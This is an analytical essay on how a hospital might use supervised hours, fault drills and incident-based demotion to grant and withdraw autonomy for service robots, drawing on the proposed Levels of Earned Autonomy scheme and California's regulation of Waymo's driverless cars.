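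Someone other than the maker should hold the data. Lin and colleagues point out that a system's operator usually has both the best records and a stake in the result. The preprint *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes independent monitoring to produce evidence of how a machine behaved.

### The Levels of Earned Autonomy

Wybe Labs has proposed a scheme that uses such records to set a robot's permissions. Eide and Holt call it the Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA). Each permission applies to one robot, task and site, so a hospital robot could have more freedom in the storeroom than at the bedside.

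The autonomy levels are A0 (remote control), A1 (assisted execution), A2 (supervised autonomy), A3 (conditional autonomy), A4 (limited high autonomy) and A5 (open autonomy). No robot can qualify for A5, because Eide and Holt think no available evidence could support it. The type of contact a robot has with people sets further limits.

| Contact | Hospital example | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sorting boxes in a locked storeroom | A4 |
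| Working near people or talking to them | Delivering dressings | A4 |
| Physical assistance | Lifting a patient out of bed | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical action | Placing a needle | A1, as a tool of the clinical staff |

These limits are one of the better ideas in the proposal, because a robot can make any number of deliveries without incident and still be unable to lift a patient.

When something unexpected happens, the robot has to follow a fallback procedure: secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person, and wait. Withdrawing is dangerous after an unexplained contact, as the Cruise collision showed, so the procedure needs an exception that keeps the robot still.

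A permission starts as provisional and becomes "earned" after enough supervised work. If the robot later fails to meet the conditions, the scheme automatically suspends the permission and lowers it by one level. A minor injury or a near miss also suspends it, and any harm to a vulnerable person revokes it. Automatic demotion prevents a busy manager from postponing an unpleasant decision. However, it gives staff who depend on the robot a reason to record a near miss as a harmless irregularity, so someone outside the ward should classify incidents.

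For conditional autonomy near people in a care institution, LEA requires at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions due to the robot's behaviour per 100 hours, correct use of the fallback ladder in at least 98% of cases, and no unresolved near miss or injury. Eide and Holt say nobody has validated these numbers empirically.

### What 400 hours can prove

One intervention in 400 hours is exactly 0.25 per 100 hours, so the robot passes, but a much worse robot could pass by luck. Assume that interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, and that m is the number to expect in the period. The chance of seeing at most one is:

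e^(−m) × (1 + m)

This chance is 5% when m is 4.74, which over 400 hours is about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. That is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would have at most a 5% chance of occurring, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains for failure-free tests.

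With no interventions, the formula reduces to e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 3.0. To show a rate of at most 0.25 per 100 hours, the robot therefore needs 3.0 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 hours without an intervention. If one intervention occurs, it needs about 1,900 hours in total.

The stricter test has a cost, because it also rejects many good robots.

| True rate per 100 hours | Chance of at most 1 intervention in 400 hours | Chance of none in 1,200 hours |
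|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 9% | Almost zero |

A robot that needs four times as many interventions as LEA allows has a 9% chance of passing the 400-hour test. If the maker may repeat the test, the robot has a more than 50% chance of passing at least once in eight separate periods. The hospital should therefore set the start of the assessment in advance and count failed attempts.

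Other evidence can shorten the test. Zhao and colleagues combine road-test results with what engineers already have good reason to believe, and assume the worst about everything else. For the hospital's robot, suppose that verified safety controllers and a record of similar robots justify 80% confidence that the true intervention rate is at most 0.05 per 100 hours. In the worst case, the remaining 20% lies just above the limit of 0.25. The hospital would then be 95% confident that the robot meets the limit after about 780 hours without an intervention. If it started out only 50% confident, it would need about 1,470 hours. The result is only as reliable as the initial confidence figure, and a sales brochure would not justify 80%.

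The 98% requirement for fallbacks is easier to test, because the hospital can cause faults deliberately. If the fallbacks respond correctly to 149 faults in a row, the hospital can be 95% confident that they are at least 98% reliable. A team could run these tests in a few weeks.

Official mileage rules have the same weakness as LEA's hours. California now requires 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car at each stage before commercial service. Completing those miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes no more than about once every 17,000 miles. The state also asks for a structured safety case, in which the company explains why its evidence is sufficient, so the mileage is better seen as a minimum.

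LEA's threshold has another problem that more hours don't solve. A supervisor who never looks at the screen will record no interventions in 1,200 hours, so the robot will pass unless somebody gets hurt or reports a near miss. The hours should therefore count only if the supervisor also passes unannounced drills during the same period and reviewers find no missed hazards in the recordings.

### What should reset the evidence

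*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence is still valid after a material change, and says that changes in tools, calibration, communication and human behaviour can all alter the risk. The hospital has to decide which results each change affects.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained AI model | The whole test plan and all supervised hours |
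| New gripper | Stops and hours of work with the arm, but not the driving hours |
| New ward | Drills and supervised hours on that ward |
| Higher speed limit | Time budgets, stopping tests and driving hours |
| New console, or more robots per supervisor | Unannounced drills and simultaneous requests |

California takes a similar approach to driverless test permits. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists the changes that require a company to have its permit modified, such as a new type of road, a new area, a different vehicle model, or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. A new software version isn't on the list, although companies must state the version on their application so that the DMV can track the risks of each one. Leaving software updates off the list seems too lenient for a robot whose behaviour comes mostly from a learned model.

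A robot that works eight hours a day needs 150 days to complete 1,200 hours, so it would never finish if the maker updated the model every month and each update caused a full reset. The hospital can limit the maker to two updates a year, or pool the hours of several identical robots on the same ward. Three robots would finish in 50 days, though pooling doesn't detect a fault in one robot's sensors. Urgent security fixes can't wait, but if they leave the model and its controllers unchanged, repeating the stop and fault tests may be enough.

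LEA deals with change by limiting how much autonomy a learning robot can have. A robot that doesn't learn, or changes only through tested updates, can reach A4. One that learns on site can reach only A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet can reach only A2 unless each site approves its updates. Evidence gathered in a factory also doesn't transfer to a hospital, nor does evidence from a hospital transfer to a private home.

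### Reducing and restoring supervision on the ward

The hospital can now reduce supervision one task at a time. The steps below are a suggestion for the delivery robot.

| Step | Supervision | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attendant walks beside the robot, and the supervisor approves every arm movement | Stop, sensor and network tests in an empty corridor |
| 2 | The supervisor watches live video and approves arm movements near patients | 60 drills in a row without a miss, and a correct exit in every phase |
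| 3 | She watches the arm live but only answers requests while the robot drives | 1,200 driving hours without a needed intervention or a missed hazard |
| 4 | She only answers requests, and watches a random 5% of trips | 3,000 shelf deliveries without a needed intervention or a missed hazard |

The last row counts deliveries rather than hours because the danger comes from the arm, and an hour may contain one delivery or ten. If 3,000 deliveries are completed without needing an intervention, the same arithmetic as before shows that no more than about one delivery in 1,000 needs one.

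Good results are not enough to move a robot to step 3 if a hazard is rare and the robot can't recognise it. A patient may sit slumped in the corridor only once a year, so 1,200 hours could easily pass without this happening. Before the supervisor stops watching the corridors, the hospital should use the dummy to test whether the robot keeps well clear of everything on the floor. The lifting robot stays at step 2 however well it performs.

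After step 4, the hospital can learn almost nothing from the intervention rate, because hardly anyone is watching the robots. Watching a random 5% of trips helps, but at eight hours a day it would take more than eight years to collect 1,200 watched hours. The hospital will discover problems sooner from near misses, continued drills and robots that staff have to rescue.

Restoring supervision should take far less evidence than reducing it. One near miss with a patient, one missed dummy or one wrong exit is enough to return the robot to the previous level of supervision for that task and place, while the rest of its work continues. Before 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now limit the number of cars, the area, the hours or the weather, or require a test driver in the car.

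Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three driverless Waymo cars entered a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways but still allowed them on other streets. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere and said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

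Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV said the November incidents came after corrective actions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. An average crash rate can fall while one dangerous weakness remains, so a hospital should track each type of hazard separately.

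A software fix therefore shouldn't restore a permission by itself. On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that a software update handles the recall. If a hospital robot fails to avoid the dummy, the maker should fix the fault. The hospital should then repeat that drill about 60 times, with the dummy in different positions and lighting, before it restores the robot's previous level of autonomy. Because the update has also changed the robot, the hospital then has to repeat the other tests.

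Returning robots to an earlier step also requires staff. If a faulty update sends eleven robots from step 4 to step 2 on the same morning, the hospital needs several supervisors to watch live video. It should decide beforehand which robots it will park and who will carry the dressings in their place.
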